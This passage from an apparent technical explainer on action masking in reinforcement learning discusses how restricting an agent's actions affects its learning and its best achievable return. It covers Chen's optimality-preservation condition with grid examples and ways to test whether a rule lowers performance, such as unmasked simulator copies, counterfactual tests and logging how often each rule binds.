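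Reducing the available actions did not always speed up learning either. The agent with five values reached a fixed reward target after 1.41 million steps and the unrestricted agent after 1.88 million, but the masked agent took 2.75 million. Agents with only three steering values learned poorly and never reached the final tests. Huang and Ontañón likewise warn that reduced action spaces can be hard to tune and sometimes do harm.

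On the one-turn routes, the agent with the highest reward reached the goal least often. The reward for staying in the lane accumulates at every step, so a long drive that misses the goal can earn more than a short one that reaches it. A designer measuring how much a rule reduces performance should therefore compare success rates as well as returns.

Potteiger and colleagues also trained agents with and without masks, using the same reward. In their most complex task, masked agents succeeded at least 80% of the time and unmasked agents at most 70%. In a task with a robot gripper and two possible targets, the unmasked agents sometimes did better. Potteiger and colleagues acknowledge that a mask can keep an agent from finding a better solution, but the ranges of results across the four runs overlapped, so the difference may be due to chance.

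Ablations of masks on invalid actions can't measure how much a rule lowers the best achievable reward. In *Flexible Manufacturing Systems Intralogistics* (2026), reward levelled off after 200,000 steps with such a mask and remained lower and unstable without it. A correct mask of this kind doesn't lower the best achievable reward, so the whole difference reflects how well the agents learned.

### When a restriction preserves the optimum

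A rule doesn't lower the best achievable return if at least one optimal policy already obeys it. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) studies the related question of whether an agent that always obeys a rule can still learn the values it would have learned without the rule. It can't if the rule always forbids an action in some state, because learning those values requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. It may still be able to if the rule depends on how the agent reached the state.

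Chen proves that a rule preserves optimality in this sense if and only if, for every state and action, some permitted sequence of moves reaches the state and the rule then permits the action. Enforcing the rule requires no model of the environment, but checking this condition in advance requires a known, deterministic environment.

Chen's examples use a 4 × 4 grid in which the agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right. It moves one cell at a time and stays where it is if it hits an edge. One rule forbids two moves to the right in a row. An agent that has just moved right into a cell in the top row can't move right again, but it could if it had reached that cell by going down, right and up. The same is true everywhere else, so the rule passes. Another rule allows a move to the right only immediately after a move down. No downward move ends in the top row, so the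 agent can never move right there, and the rule fails.

Whether a rule passes this test doesn't determine whether it lowers the best possible return. Suppose each step has a reward of −1. The rule that fails still permits down, right, down, right, down, right, which reaches the goal in six steps, the fewest possible, so it doesn't lower the best return from the start. The rule that passes does lower it if the goal moves to the top right corner. The agent could reach that goal with three moves to the right, but the rule makes it put another move between each pair, for example by bumping into the top edge, so it needs five. This lowers the best return by 2, although the agent can learn the value of every move.

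An agent under a rule that passes can therefore help measure how much the rule lowers the best return, without breaking the rule. Its Q-values converge to those of the unrestricted problem, which here give a best return of −3, and the designer can compare this with the best permitted route's −5. This works only if the update target includes all actions and the program keeps one set of estimates per cell. If the agent's input also includes its last move, moving right immediately after a move to the right becomes a separate case that the agent never tries.

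The rule against gambling with low reserves fails Chen's condition. Reserves are part of the state, so no sequence of moves leads to a low-reserve state in which gambling is permitted.

### Finding out whether a rule is mistaken

A designer can't use the agent's own experience under such a rule to find out that the rule is wrong. For example, two versions of a game might differ only in what happens when a player with low reserves gambles, with an average return of 6 in one version and −20 in the other. A masked agent that starts with the same network and random numbers behaves identically in both and produces identical logs, so a designer can't tell from the logs which version the agent is playing, however long it plays.

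The evidence has to come from somewhere else. If a simulator is available and violations in it are harmless, the designer can train an unmasked copy of the agent there. The designer should record how often the copy takes each forbidden action and what follows, including outcomes that the reward omits, such as ruin. A high return is informative only if the simulator represents the risks correctly. A low return doesn't prove that the rule is harmless, because the copy may have learned badly, for example through the suppression of useful actions that Zabounidis and colleagues found in unmasked training. If the original mask also removes invalid actions, the copy should keep that part, so that the comparison isolates the designer's rule. (With SB3-Contrib, setting `use_masking` to false turns off the whole mask.)

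The designer can also run a test that takes less compute because it needs no new training. The designer saves simulator states in which the rule applies, takes the forbidden action once from each, and lets the masked policy continue from there. In the low-reserve state of the two-turn game, gambling returns 6 and the best allowed action returns 1, so the forbidden action gains 5. The rule lowers the total return by only 2, because the player gives up 3 by advancing to reach this state. If the masked policy is the best one that obeys the rule, and no forbidden action gains anything in any state, the rule does not lower the best possible return.

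When there are several rules, relaxing one at a time shows which ones matter. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly recommends starting an action set with only the necessary actions and adding others once the agent can learn. After each change, the agent needs more training to learn the value of the newly allowed action. The designer can also relax a rule's threshold in steps, much as Stappert and colleagues compared several thresholds for switching off air conditioning.

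Relaxing one rule at a time can miss overlaps between rules. If one rule forbids gambling with low reserves and another forbids it for three turns after a loss, both may block the same gambles, so dropping only one may change little. The designer can also test each rule with all the others switched off. For five rules, the two kinds of test take ten versions of the agent, while testing every combination would take 32.

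Finally, the program should record how often each rule binds, that is, blocks an action the agent would otherwise have taken. A masked agent's log can show how often a rule excluded an action, but as explained earlier, the agent's raw probabilities are a poor guide to what it would have done without the rule. The unmasked copy gives a better estimate. If a rule would never have blocked an action that copy took, it probably has little effect on performance in the situations tested.

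A low count for the masked agent is less reassuring. In the two-turn game, that agent learns to hold on the first turn and never has low reserves again. Its log therefore records no excluded actions, even though the rule lowers its score by 2 points in every game. The unmasked copy advances and gambles every time, so its log records one action per game that the rule would have excluded.
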